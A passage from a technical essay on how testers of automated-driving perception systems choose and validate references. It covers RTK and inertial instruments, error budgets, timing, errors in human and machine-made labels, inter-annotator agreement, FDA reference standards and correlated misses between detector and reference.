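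RTK without other sensors is useless as a reference indoors. *An RTK-SLAM Dataset for Absolute Accuracy Evaluation in GNSS-Degraded Environments* (2026) checked positions with a total station, a surveyor's instrument that measures angles and distances optically. Indoors, RTK alone was off by tens of metres, while systems that combined it with cameras or lidar were accurate to decimetres. Under open sky, the combined systems were accurate to centimetres. A shuttle route across a campus with trees, arcades and tall buildings could include several of these conditions, so its testers would need an accuracy figure for each test site.

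### Equipping a pedestrian

Reference instruments are harder to fit to a person than to a car. Scheiner, Haag and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Ground Truth Estimation For Automotive Radar Tracking Applications*, put a satellite receiver and an inertial unit in a backpack and the antenna on a hat. A pedestrian and a cyclist wore the equipment while following a figure-of-eight course in front of a radar. The inertial unit's standard software was set up for minimum speeds and turning rates that suited vehicles better than people on foot, and position errors accumulated until the researchers adjusted the settings.

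The software then used the positions to decide which radar points belonged to the person. For a pedestrian, it took every point inside an ellipse at least 1.5 m long and 1.2 m wide. In runs with good reception, it found 99.6% of the points that a human expert had assigned to the pedestrian or cyclist. In the one sequence of about ten where reception failed noticeably, it found 86.4% with satellite positions alone and 97.7% when the inertial unit contributed. These percentages show that the method can label radar points reliably, but they don't establish centimetre accuracy, because a position that is 20 cm out still leaves most of a person's points inside such a large ellipse.

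The equipment can also change what the system under test detects. Scheiner and colleagues compared runs with and without the backpack and found that it slightly widened the pedestrian's radar outline, as they would expect of any ordinary backpack. A companion paper, *Automated Ground Truth Estimation of Vulnerable Road Users in Automotive Radar Data* (2019), recommends including some conventionally labelled data to guard against this small bias. Equipment mounted on cars causes the same problem. Berthold and colleagues designed their roof racks to minimise interference but could not avoid some effect on the sensors. They suggest hidden antennas for future datasets.

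Euro NCAP avoids the backpack by using a standard articulated dummy. The protocol defines the dummy's position as that of its hip in turning scenarios, and as that of the centre of its back when the car approaches from behind. A tester using human volunteers also has to choose a reference point, because an antenna on a hat moves forward when the wearer leans into a run and may end up some centimetres ahead of the centre of her body.

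### What a reference system has to satisfy

Brahmi, Siedersberger and colleagues based the list of requirements in *Reference Systems for Environmental Perception* on experience with such instruments. They wrote for driver-assistance systems, and their own reference consisted of satellite and inertial units on several vehicles that exchanged data by radio.

The first requirement is that the reference be portable enough to accompany the system under test, so that testers can use it in different environments. A roadside station does not meet this requirement, although it may be adequate for a test at one junction.

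The reference must also report its own uncertainty, and the reported value must agree with its real errors. Brahmi and colleagues call this property "self-esteem". Testers can check it by comparing the reference with a more accurate instrument. If the reference's errors are roughly normal and its reported standard deviation is 2 cm, about 95% of the differences between the two instruments should be smaller than 4 cm, ignoring the better instrument's own small error. For their own system, Brahmi and colleagues cite earlier tests in which a vehicle drove the same route repeatedly while an accurate laser sensor located the edges of buildings. Those tests compared the reported uncertainty with the spread of the measurements.

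Some receivers report only a status code. *GOOSELoc* (2026), an off-road localisation benchmark, uses codes that correspond to centimetre accuracy, decimetre accuracy and "other". It argues that positions marked "other" can still be good, because the routes had few turns and the high-grade inertial unit bridged the gaps between accurate satellite positions. This is plausible for that unit, but it is not a measurement of drift. *ForVis* is stricter and keeps satellite data from under the trees only as auxiliary information. A tester who has no independent check on the inertial unit should do the same.

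Brahmi and colleagues use "reliability" to mean that the reference maintains a minimum quality for a specified time, which they derive from the length of a measurement. If the hypothetical shuttle's approach lasts 30 seconds, a reference that loses its accuracy after 20 seconds does not meet the requirement, even if its average accuracy is high.

The reference system's field of view must cover at least the volume that the sensors under test cover. Brahmi and colleagues consider their system to meet this requirement up to the range of its radio link, for example 250 m, which exceeds the range of the sensors. This coverage is limited to equipped vehicles and to fixed objects, such as traffic cones, whose positions testers have surveyed in advance.

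### The ten-to-one rule

Brahmi and colleagues give a general rule that the reference should be an order of magnitude more accurate than the system under test is required or expected to be. If testers take the shuttle's 0.5 m limit as its required accuracy, the reference needs to be accurate to about 5 cm.

Suppose the detector's errors have a standard deviation of $s$ and the reference's have a standard deviation of $r$. If the two are independent, the measured differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2 + r^2}$. With a ten-to-one ratio ($r = s/10$), this is only 0.5% larger than $s$, so testers can ignore the reference's contribution. With $r = s/3$ it is about 5% larger, and with $r = s$ it is 41% larger. This calculation covers only random error and does not account for bias.

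Brahmi and colleagues accept a reference less than ten times as accurate as the system under test because driver-assistance sensors have themselves become very accurate. The reference can be only slightly better than the system if its reliability is guaranteed and nothing more accurate is available. This exception is practical, but the reference then contributes substantially to the measured scatter. Testers have to know how large that contribution is and allow for it in the results.

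### Time stamps and sampling rate

A position is only useful if testers know when it was true. Brahmi and colleagues require

$$|T_{\text{meas}} - T_{\text{stamp}}| \le \varepsilon_{\max}$$

where $T_{\text{meas}}$ is the moment of measurement, $T_{\text{stamp}}$ is the recorded time and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest tolerable difference. Testers can work out the tolerance from the speed at which the vehicle and the target approach each other. If timing may add no more than 1 cm of error at 10 m/s, the time stamps have to be correct to 1 ms.

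The reference must also take readings often enough for testers to interpolate between them. Reconstructing a changing signal requires a sampling rate of at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Brahmi and colleagues point out that this is necessary but not sufficient, and cite a rule of thumb of ten times the highest frequency. They found no significant components above 10 Hz in a passenger car's movements, so the rule of thumb gives 100 readings per second.

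A reference instrument with a low sampling rate can be wrong between readings even if every reading is accurate. Suppose a pedestrian starts walking with an acceleration of 1 m/s² and the reference records her position once per second. Halfway between two readings, linear interpolation gives a position that is off by 12.5 cm. At ten readings per second, the error is about 1 mm.

### How Brahmi and colleagues checked their own reference

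Brahmi and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating a system similar to their own as ground truth without validating it. They describe several checks on their system, and the evidence is strongest for a stationary vehicle.

Brahmi and colleagues checked their reference system's stated horizontal accuracy of 2 cm by measuring the vehicle's position with a high-end satellite receiver over a long period. They accepted only receiver readings that met a set accuracy, for example 1 cm. The two systems agreed to within the expected 2 cm. The team repeats this check before reference measurements to make sure the equipment is still calibrated. The receiver was perhaps twice as accurate as the system it was checking, so the check itself relied on the exception to the ten-to-one rule. Both instruments also used satellites, so they could have shared some errors. The team acknowledges that a full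 evaluation would ideally use a different measuring principle.

Brahmi and colleagues also built a check for a moving vehicle. They mounted landmarks on the vehicle's roof and surveyed their positions relative to the vehicle. When the vehicle breaks the beam of a light barrier, the system records the exact time and a stereo camera locates the landmarks. The system uses these locations to calculate the vehicle's true position at that instant and compares it with the reference. They report no accuracy measured with this equipment and name dynamic situations as a subject for future work, so the 2 cm figure applies to a vehicle standing still.

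The delay between the satellite receiver's timing signal and the accompanying synchronisation message was below 11 microseconds. At 10 m/s, a vehicle moves about 0.1 mm in that time. This figure excludes delays in the sensor under test, which stamps its own data. A camera, for example, may add many milliseconds between exposure and time stamp.

They used a simulation to estimate the interpolation error. They generated realistic vehicle movements at a million values per second, kept 100 values per second as the reference, and interpolated to the irregular times at which a sensor might measure. The typical (root-mean-square) position error was 0.1 cm in the direction of travel and 0.01 cm sideways, both negligible next to 2 cm.

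### An error budget for the shuttle

An error budget lists each source of error, converts it into an effect on the result and combines the effects. In the invented test, the shuttle drives at 10 m/s towards a standing pedestrian 40 m ahead, and both carry an RTK receiver. All values in the budget are standard uncertainties.

| Source of error | Size | Effect at 40 m | Effect squared (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
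| Shuttle's receiver | 2 cm | 2 cm | 4 |
| Pedestrian's receiver | 2 cm | 2 cm | 4 |
| Shuttle's heading | 0.1° | 7 cm | 49 |
| Mounting of the units | 5 cm | 5 cm | 25 |
| Timing | 20 ms at 10 m/s | 20 cm | 400 |

The heading error moves the pedestrian sideways by 40 m × tan 0.1°, or 7 cm. Her own heading doesn't affect her position, so this term appears once. The mounting term covers the offsets between each antenna and the point that the test treats as the position of the shuttle or the pedestrian. The combined uncertainty is

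$$u = \sqrt{2^2 + 2^2 + 7^2 + 5^2 + 20^2} \approx 22 \text{ cm}$$

If better synchronisation reduces the timing uncertainty to 1 ms, the last term falls from 20 cm to 1 cm and the total falls to about 9 cm.

Squaring the terms, adding the squares and taking the square root is called adding in quadrature. It is right for independent errors because they partly cancel. Suppose one error is either +3 or −3 cm and another is either +4 or −4 cm, with all four combinations equally likely. The total is then +7, +1, −1 or −7 cm. The squares of these totals average 25 cm², so the typical total is 5 cm, which is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}$ rather than 3 + 4.

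The formula that Brahmi and colleagues print for combining uncertainties adds the terms linearly, although they state that the errors are uncorrelated. For a quantity $\delta$ calculated from measured values $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$, their formula and the one for uncorrelated errors are

$$\Delta\delta = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\,\Delta\varepsilon_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_\delta = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\right)^2 u_i^2}$$

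where each derivative states how strongly $\delta$ responds to a change in that measured value. The difference is large even in a simple case. The distance between the shuttle and the pedestrian is one position minus the other, so the derivatives are +1 and −1. With 2 cm for each receiver, the printed formula gives 2 − 2 = 0 cm. That would be correct if both receivers always had exactly the same error. For independent errors, the right answer is 2.8 cm. Testers who ignore the signs and add the sizes get a worst case: 36 cm for the first shuttle budget and 17 cm for the second.

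Because the errors add in quadrature, reducing the largest one generally lowers the total most. In the first budget, timing accounts for 400 of the 482 cm², so halving both receivers' errors would reduce the total by less than 2 mm. Slowing to 5 m/s would reduce the timing term to 10 cm and the total to about 13 cm, without any new equipment.

With good timing, heading contributes the most to the total uncertainty. Units as accurate as those of Berthold and colleagues, with 1 cm in position and 0.03° in heading, would reduce the total to about 6 cm, most of it from mounting. Between tall buildings, though, both receivers might have an uncertainty of 15 cm, and the total would then be about 23 cm even with time stamps accurate to 1 ms.

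The 0.5 m limit is between five and six times 9 cm, and little more than twice 22 cm. Neither ratio meets the ten-to-one rule, so testers would have to account for the reference's uncertainty when they give verdicts.

### Removing a constant delay

The budget treats the 20 ms as random, with the time stamp sometimes early and sometimes late. But much of the delay is often constant. If the reference stamps every reading 20 ms late, the shuttle has driven another 20 cm by the recorded time, so the reference distance to the pedestrian is always 20 cm too long. This error is a bias, so it does not belong in the quadrature sum.

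Testers should measure a constant delay in the reference and subtract it. A light barrier at a surveyed position gives them an independent time and place to compare against. The error from a delay grows with speed, while an offset between the antenna and the shuttle's front stays the same, so testers can separate the two by running the shuttle at several speeds. Suppose the reference places the shuttle 10 cm behind its true position at 2.5 m/s, 15 cm behind at 5 m/s and 25 cm behind at 10 m/s. The error rises by 2 cm for each additional metre per second, which means a delay of 20 ms. The remaining 5 cm is the offset. After both corrections, only the variation in the delay and the uncertainty of the corrections belong in the budget.

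Comparing the reference with the detector cannot replace this check, because the detector has its own delay and the comparison shows only the difference between the two delays. Testers also should not shift and rotate one track to best fit the other before calculating errors. This alignment is common in localisation research, but the *RTK-SLAM* dataset paper warns that it absorbs systematic errors and makes tracks look more accurate than they are. In the shuttle test, it could completely hide a constant 20 cm error.

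## Using human and machine-made labels as the reference

Pedestrians in ordinary traffic don't carry reference instruments, so the reference for them is usually a set of labels. Each label is a box with a class that annotators or software add to a recording afterwards.

### From the written policy to the released labels

Labelling starts with a written policy, and if the policy is vague, different annotators will draw different boxes around the same object. The practitioners in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) blamed inaccurate boxes on ambiguous rules for partly hidden objects, differing ideas of where an object ends, tired annotators, loose tolerances in quality checks and unstable software. One warned against "optimistic annotations", because underestimating an object's size causes problems for collision avoidance.

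Even a clear policy can define an object differently from the system under test. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to estimate the dimensions of vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset. The model's widths and heights were nearly always smaller than the human labels', probably because the model gave factory dimensions, while the labels may include wing mirrors and antennas. A test would record an error for nearly every vehicle, although both sets of numbers could be right under their own definitions.

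In the first pass, a person or, now often, a model finds the objects and draws boxes around them. A labelling model doesn't have to run in real time, so it can be large and slow, and it can use frames recorded after the one it is labelling. If the first pass overlooks a pedestrian, the reference has a missing label unless a later step adds it. The reference can also contain a phantom label, for example when the model mistakes a reflection in a shop window for a person and no one deletes the box.

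Annotators then correct the first pass. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that annotators can check a box or class by looking at an existing label, but have to search the whole image to find a missing one. Missing labels are therefore the errors most likely to remain after correction.

Annotators also tend to accept suggested labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared how people classified the same objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the share of answers that agreed with it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, but had no such effect for KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. When a model related to the system under test makes the suggestions, this tendency biases the labels in the system's favour.

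The next step is to review the labels. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a development centre that sends short recordings to outside vendors for labelling and then has its own experts audit the results. The experts can't check everything. A review also does little lasting good if nobody passes its findings back to the annotators. The 2025 practitioner study calls this fault a missing feedback loop.

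Before release, software filters and converts the labels. It may delete very small boxes, merge several annotators' boxes for the same object and give every box in a frame the same time stamp. If the merging fails, one pedestrian ends up with two boxes. A detector that correctly reports her once is then scored as missing the second box.

In *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, another version of his checklist, Hoss (2023) recommends describing how people and software carried out the policy.

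### How many labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) drew wide attention to label errors. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio, and crowd workers checked them. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Most of those errors were wrong classes, but in datasets of driving scenes, missing labels are usually the larger problem.

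Kang and colleagues found labelling errors in 32 of the 46 scenes they searched in a public dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft and labelled by leading commercial vendors. In a separate 15-second scene from their own organisation, an exhaustive audit found 24 objects that the labellers had missed for the entire time they were in view. One scene is not enough to estimate a general rate, but the omissions in the two datasets included objects that matter for driving. One was a motorcycle close to the vehicle, visible for less than a second, which both the vendor and the first internal audit missed.

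Penquitt and colleagues measured the problem for pedestrians in 2025 by relabelling 1,497 KITTI images. Annotators searched each image in two ways, by drawing boxes directly and by marking people with points before drawing boxes around them. For each box, at least 11 people then answered whether it contained a real human, and at least 11 said what the person was doing. The researchers calculated the probability that a box contained a pedestrian by multiplying the share of "human" answers by the share of answers for walking, running or standing.

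The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. The number of overlooked pedestrians depends heavily on which ones count:

| Overlooked pedestrians included in the count | Number | Relative to the 896 original labels |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, anywhere in the image, probability at least 0.5 | 683 | 76% |
| At least 25 pixels tall, outside areas that KITTI marks "don't care", probability at least 0.5 | 228 | 25% |
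| At least 40 pixels tall, outside those areas, probability at least 0.8 | 42 | 5% |

The first row overstates the labellers' mistakes because KITTI deliberately leaves objects in "don't care" areas unlabelled. The errors in the last row are hard to excuse because they involve large figures that most annotators recognised as pedestrians. The 5% rate in that row is about five times the invented shuttle's permitted miss rate.

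In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues extended the work to all seven object classes they used in KITTI and to three other datasets. In KITTI, they found missing boxes equal to 57.4% of the number of original labels, misaligned boxes equal to 18.1%, and wrong classes equal to 2.6%. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8, these figures fell to 2.4%, 5.5% and 1.2%. Misaligned boxes were then the most common error, so a label error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the size limit and the types of error it includes.

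Experts also checked both the old and the new labels. They reviewed 600 randomly chosen images from each dataset except Cityscapes, another street dataset, for which they reviewed all 500 validation images. In Cityscapes, they found that the original labels missed 11.1% of visible objects and the new labels missed 3.8%. In KITTI, counting objects in "don't care" areas, the original labels missed 41.5%, and the new labels still missed 11.6% despite the expensive relabelling. Only one expert reviewed each image, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

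The 2025 pedestrian labels did much better, with a check of 200 images suggesting that they missed about 0.5% of pedestrians. The two studies counted different things, but the search method may also have contributed to the difference. In the 2025 study, annotators who drew boxes directly produced 2,833 boxes, and those who marked points first produced 2,099. The 2026 study used only the points-first method.

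Replacing the labels can change which detector scores highest. On the original KITTI labels, RT-DETR scored 78.5 in average precision and Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, scored 29.2. On the new labels, RT-DETR scored 27.3 and Grounding DINO scored 39.4. Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six to first, although the 2026 study describes rankings as largely stable across its datasets. RT-DETR had been trained on KITTI's original labels and had probably learned to leave out the same objects as the labellers. The new labels also follow a different labelling policy, so mistakes in the original labels don't explain the whole change.

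### How accurately people place boxes

Labels can also misplace an object they correctly identify. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) reports an early study of how consistently people draw three-dimensional boxes. Experienced labellers independently relabelled five Waymo sequences three times each. The researchers then measured the overlap between the new vehicle boxes and the published ones, using intersection over union.

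Seen from above, the boxes had an average overlap of 0.91 for vehicles within 30 m, 0.87 between 30 and 50 m, and 0.83 beyond 50 m. For a car 4.8 m long, shifting a box along its length by about 0.2 m, 0.3 m and 0.5 m would produce these overlaps. Typical shifts were probably smaller, because some of the disagreement was about size instead of position, but labels with this much scatter would still be a poor reference for a 0.5 m limit. The comparison left out any box that had no counterpart in the published labels, so it gives no information about missing objects.

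The same study scored the human labels as if they were a detector's output. The labellers reached an average precision of 86 when the required three-dimensional overlap was 0.7, but only 60 when it was 0.8. A detector as good as an experienced labeller would therefore look mediocre under the stricter rule, and one that scored higher might have learned the habits of whoever made the published labels.

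Disagreement between labellers doesn't reveal errors that they all make. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) report such an error in the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes and in their own data. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, but all the boxes from one scan share a time stamp. Annotators fit each box to laser points that may have been recorded tens of milliseconds before or after that time, so boxes around moving objects can be in the wrong place. A car at 30 m/s moves 3 m during one scan.

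To correct the boxes, Justo Miro and colleagues estimated each object's speed, acceleration and turning rate from several frames. They used these estimates to shift the laser points to where they would have been at the time stamp, then searched for boxes that fitted the shifted points and formed a physically possible path. They found some original boxes up to 2.5 m out of place. These errors affected benchmark scores by more than a new method usually improves on the previous best.

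Pedestrians move more slowly, so the errors for them are smaller. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm during a scan, but a child running at 5 m/s moves 50 cm, which is the invented shuttle's entire tolerance.

### Labels made by models

Models can now match people on some labelling tasks. On the five Waymo sequences, the 2021 study's automatic labels scored 85 at an overlap of 0.7, one point below the human average, and *DetZero* (2023) scored almost four points above that average. Both systems were scored on vehicles, against the published human labels. *DetZero* says the people relabelled from single frames, which would put them at a disadvantage against software that used whole sequences. *DetZero*'s automatic labels included fewer pedestrians than the human labels, particularly distant ones that were hard to see. This could be a serious weakness for the invented shuttle, which has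 to find pedestrians at 40 m.

An audit of *CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam recordings with boxes from a detector, found a similar pattern. One of the dataset's makers reviewed 480 frames and judged all 1,296 boxes correct, but found 423 objects with no box. The labels therefore covered about 75% of the objects. The reviewer could see the detector's boxes while judging them, and *CROWD* acknowledges that this may have made the reviewer too ready to accept them. The detector's confidence threshold was 0.7, and a lower one would probably have produced fewer missing labels but more phantom labels.

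Models that accept class names as text can label new categories without special training. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) shows examples in which such models found some objects that human labellers had missed. In one daytime driving scene, the best model's labels were more accurate than the human ones. In a night scene, another model labelled a train as a bus. The models also mislabelled objects from rare classes, labelling a steak knife as an ordinary knife and a car battery as a box. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of error is.

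Testers can also use models to check labels. Kang and colleagues built a tool that learns typical sizes and speeds from existing labels, then looks for objects that a detector tracks consistently but nobody has labelled. In the exhaustively audited scene, its ten highest-ranked suggestions per class included 18 of the 24 missing objects. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) used one model to pick out suspicious labels in KITTI and nuImages and a vision-language model to check them. Without extra training, the vision-language model was good at detecting errors of meaning, such as a wrong class, but poor at detecting errors of position.

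Tools that use a detector to find missing labels can suggest only objects that the detector has found. In the 2025 KITTI study, the detectors missed up to 44% of the unlabelled pedestrians, and up to 66% when the count included very small figures. Checking labels with a model is a cheap way to correct some of them, but the number of errors it finds is only a lower bound on the total.

Poor human checking can make labels worse. In that study, the low-quality procedures introduced more errors than they removed. The procedure that took the least work, about 38 seconds per box, asked 11 people whether each box contained a pedestrian. It introduced several hundred errors, judged against the best labels, which took about 125 seconds per box to validate. One reason is that 11 answers left the probability that a box contained a pedestrian uncertain, with a 95% interval that was 0.41 wide on average.

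### Repeat labelling and agreement beyond chance

The most direct way to check consistency is to have a second person label part of the data without seeing the first person's labels. For example, two people could separately decide whether each of the same 200 boxes contains a pedestrian.

| | B: pedestrian | B: not a pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| A: not a pedestrian | 12 | 8 | 20 |
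| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

They agree on 178 boxes, or 89%. But both say "pedestrian" about nine times in ten, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Chance alone would produce the same answer with a probability of 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.828. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two people achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.89 - 0.828}{1 - 0.828} = 0.36$$

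where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each person had said "pedestrian" for half of the boxes and they had again agreed on 89%, kappa would have been 0.78. The low value in the table comes from the difficult boxes: of the 30 that at least one person rejected, both rejected only 8.

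Kappa works when two labellers label a fixed list of boxes, but not when they search for objects and draw the boxes themselves, because nobody can count the empty places where both correctly drew nothing. For the search, testers can report the share of each labeller's boxes that the other also drew.

Two labelers can also estimate how many objects they both missed. Suppose labeler A finds 95 pedestrians, labeler B finds 90, and 88 are the same. B found 88 of A's 95, or about 93%. If B finds 93% of all pedestrians, the total is 90 / 0.93, or about 97. Together they found 95 + 90 − 88 = 97, so the estimate suggests they missed almost nobody. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way.

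### Why agreement is not accuracy

That estimate assumes that a pedestrian whom A overlooks is no harder than others for B to find. In real recordings, both labellers are likely to overlook the same people, such as a man in a dark coat at the edge of a streetlight's beam. If five such people passed the vehicle and neither labeller could see them in the image, the true total is 102, but the calculation still gives 97.

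Adding labellers doesn't correct the mistakes they all make. Suppose three labellers each independently overlook 5% of the pedestrians who are visible in a recording. A majority vote overlooks only 0.7% of them, because at least two labellers have to miss the same pedestrian. Now suppose that another 2% of all pedestrians are too dark or blurred for anyone to recognise. The labellers all agree in missing these, so the vote misses about 2.7% of pedestrians in total, and adding more labellers can't reduce that below 2%.

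The lidar timing error has the same effect on positions. Everyone who fits a box to the same late laser points puts it in the same wrong place, and their close agreement makes the position look reliable. The class labels in the 2026 relabelling study are consistent with this. At least 11 people classified each object, yet experts judged 3.5% of the new KITTI classes wrong, compared with 3.4% of the original ones. Each figure is uncertain by more than two percentage points, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, but there was no sign of a large one.

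### Audit samples and planted errors

To measure the labels' accuracy, testers need an audit sample, a random subset of the labels that they recheck by a better method. Hoss calls this better method a "reference of the reference". It should provide information that the labellers didn't have. An auditor might look at later frames in which the man has walked into the light, thermal camera recordings, or drone footage of the same street. Having a more experienced annotator look at the same image is a weaker check.

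Auditors should draw their sample from images or stretches of recording, because checking a sample of labels can uncover phantom labels, wrong classes and loose boxes, but not missing labels. They should also search each scene before looking at the existing boxes, to avoid the difficulty *CROWD* describes.

The required sample is larger than many testers expect. If an audit of $n$ independent items finds no errors, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is $3.84/(n + 3.84)$. *CROWD*'s reviewer checked the boundaries of 225 recording segments and found none wrong, which still allows an error rate of up to 1.7%. To show that the labels in the invented shuttle test omit fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, a tenth of the permitted miss rate, testers would have to check about 3,800 pedestrians and find no omissions. Fifty frames of the same woman count as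 one item, because whatever hides her in one frame often hides her in the next.

A team can test its label review by deleting some labels, moving others and adding labels for nonexistent objects, then counting how many of these planted errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors and also find 40 real ones, the labels had about 40 / 0.8 = 50 real errors, and about 10 remain undetected.

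This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are often harder. Randomly deleted labels mostly belong to clearly visible pedestrians, while annotators mostly miss small or hidden ones. In the 2026 relabelling study, automatic error-finding methods that had performed well on artificial errors did poorly on real ones, and a simple ranking by detector confidence outperformed them all. Testers can make the exercise more realistic by reinserting real errors from earlier audits.

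### Reference standards in medical imaging

Medicine has a longer tradition of choosing and documenting the reference, which it calls the reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the options in its guidance on clinical performance assessment for computer-assisted detection devices in radiology, revised in 2022. A manufacturer may use another device, an established clinical finding such as a biopsy, a follow-up scan or other follow-up examination, or the judgement of reviewing clinicians. If it uses clinicians, it should state how many took part, their qualifications, what information they had, and how it combined their readings.

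The rule for combining readings can change the result considerably. In an invented study, three radiologists independently mark suspicious spots on a set of scans. All three mark 50 spots, exactly two mark another 20, and only one marks another 30. A detection device finds 48, 15 and 12 of these, respectively, and also marks 5 places that no radiologist marked.

| A spot counts as real if | Real spots | Found by the device | Sensitivity | False marks |
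|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any radiologist marked it | 100 | 75 | 75% | 5 |
| At least two marked it | 70 | 63 | 90% | 17 |
| All three marked it | 50 | 48 | 96% | 32 |

The device and the scans are the same in every row. Sensitivity, the share of real spots that the device finds, rises with the stricter rules because they remove the difficult spots from the count. More of the device's marks are also counted as false, because they fall on spots that one or two radiologists considered suspicious but the stricter rules exclude.

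A biopsy adds information that the scan doesn't contain, so it can settle whether a spot is cancer. But doctors usually take a biopsy only if something looks suspicious. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, the device marks 80 of them, and radiologists notice another 15. Nobody notices the last 5, so they have no biopsy and are left out of the study. The device's measured sensitivity is then 80 out of 95, or 84%, instead of 80%. A follow-up scan a year later would reveal some of those five cancers, but it would also reveal tumours that appeared after the first scan, which would be wrongly counted as misses.

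The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. For comparisons with anything weaker, it recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". A driving test report could likewise use "agreement with labels" wherever nobody has audited the labels.

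The 2007 guidance also warns against discrepant resolution, in which testers re-examine only the cases where the new test and the comparison method disagree, and recalculate the results. Perception teams do much the same when they check every apparent miss and ghost but no apparent hits or empty scenes. In the earlier invented example, the detector missed 15 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the labellers had overlooked 8 of those 15. A review of disagreements would examine the other 7 misses but not these 8, because the detector and the labels agree on them. The measured miss rate would stay at 0.7%, although the true rate is 1.5%.

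### When the categories themselves are faulty

An annotator can follow the policy and still produce a misleading label if the categories don't fit the objects being labelled. Liem and Panichella looked for such faults in ImageNet by using WordNet, a database of English word meanings, to find related pairs among the 1,000 category names, and by examining the images whose official label all four of their classifiers had missed.

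The WordNet search produced 11 pairs of synonyms, 6 pairs of identical words with different meanings (such as "crane" for the bird and the machine), and 2 pairs in which one thing is part of another. A person needs to check the list. For example, it pairs "cock" with "hammer" because both words can mean the same part of a gun, but ImageNet's "cock" is a rooster. The classifiers did confuse other pairs, including "laptop" and "notebook" (114 times in total) and two overlapping swimwear categories (102 times).

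The classifiers' confidence helped to distinguish different faults. When all four confidently agreed on a category other than the label, the image often showed something more prominent than the labelled object. For example, all four classified one image labelled "bucket" as "baseball" with full confidence. When they spread their predictions over many categories, the image sometimes had no clear object. In one image labelled "kneepad", the standard cropping step had removed the kneepad that the annotator saw and left a white patch, so the correct label for the original photograph was wrong for the image the classifiers received.

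Some categories are hard to recognise as separate objects. For 18 of the 50 images labelled "velvet", no classifier had the label among its five best guesses. Velvet is a material, so a picture of it usually shows a purse, a cushion or another object with its own category. Liem and Panichella conclude that in safety-critical uses, no system should have a perfect score on ImageNet, because it would have to treat ambiguous images as unambiguous.

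Their method finds candidates for human review and does not prove that a particular label is wrong. The same logic applies to street scenes. KITTI has separate classes for pedestrians and sitting people, so it does not class a woman on a bench as a pedestrian. If the hypothetical shuttle's detector reports her as one, a comparison that requires equal classes counts a false positive, whereas KITTI's official evaluation ignores the detection. She may stand up and step into the road a second later, so the shuttle's testers would do better to merge the two classes before counting errors.

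## Checking that the reference does not share the system's errors

A reference that omits fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians can still hide most of a detector's failures if the detector misses the same people. When a person is missing from both the reference and the detector's output, the test records no error. Testers therefore have to check that the errors are independent, meaning that the reference is no more likely to be wrong when the system under test is wrong than when it is right.

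An average error rate can also hide where the reference fails. Suppose that in the invented shuttle test, 90% of pedestrians walk past by day, when the labels omit 0.2% of them, and 10% at night, when the labels omit 5%. The labels omit only about 0.7% overall, but nearly three quarters of the omissions occur at night, when the detector is also most likely to fail.

### How shared misses lower the measured rate

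Suppose the night-time part of that invented test contains 10,000 pedestrians, and the detector and the reference each miss 500 of them, or 5%. If their errors are independent, the detector misses 5% of the 500 people whom the reference omits, which is 25 people. The detector's other 475 misses are among the 9,500 pedestrians in the reference, so its measured miss rate is 475 / 9,500 = 5%, the same as its true rate. Independent omissions therefore make the test smaller but don't distort the measured rate.

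Correlated errors do distort it. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, describe the dependence between two sensors' errors with a correlation coefficient $\rho$. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate sensors always fail together. If the system misses a share $s$ of all pedestrians and the reference misses a share $r$, their definition gives

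$$P(\text{both miss}) = sr + \rho\sqrt{s(1-s)\,r(1-r)}$$

With $s = r = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.3$, this is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, or about 1.7%. The detector and the reference now both miss about 168 people. The detector's other 332 misses are 3.5% of the 9,500 people in the reference.

| Correlation | Missed by both, of 10,000 | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5.0% | 5% |
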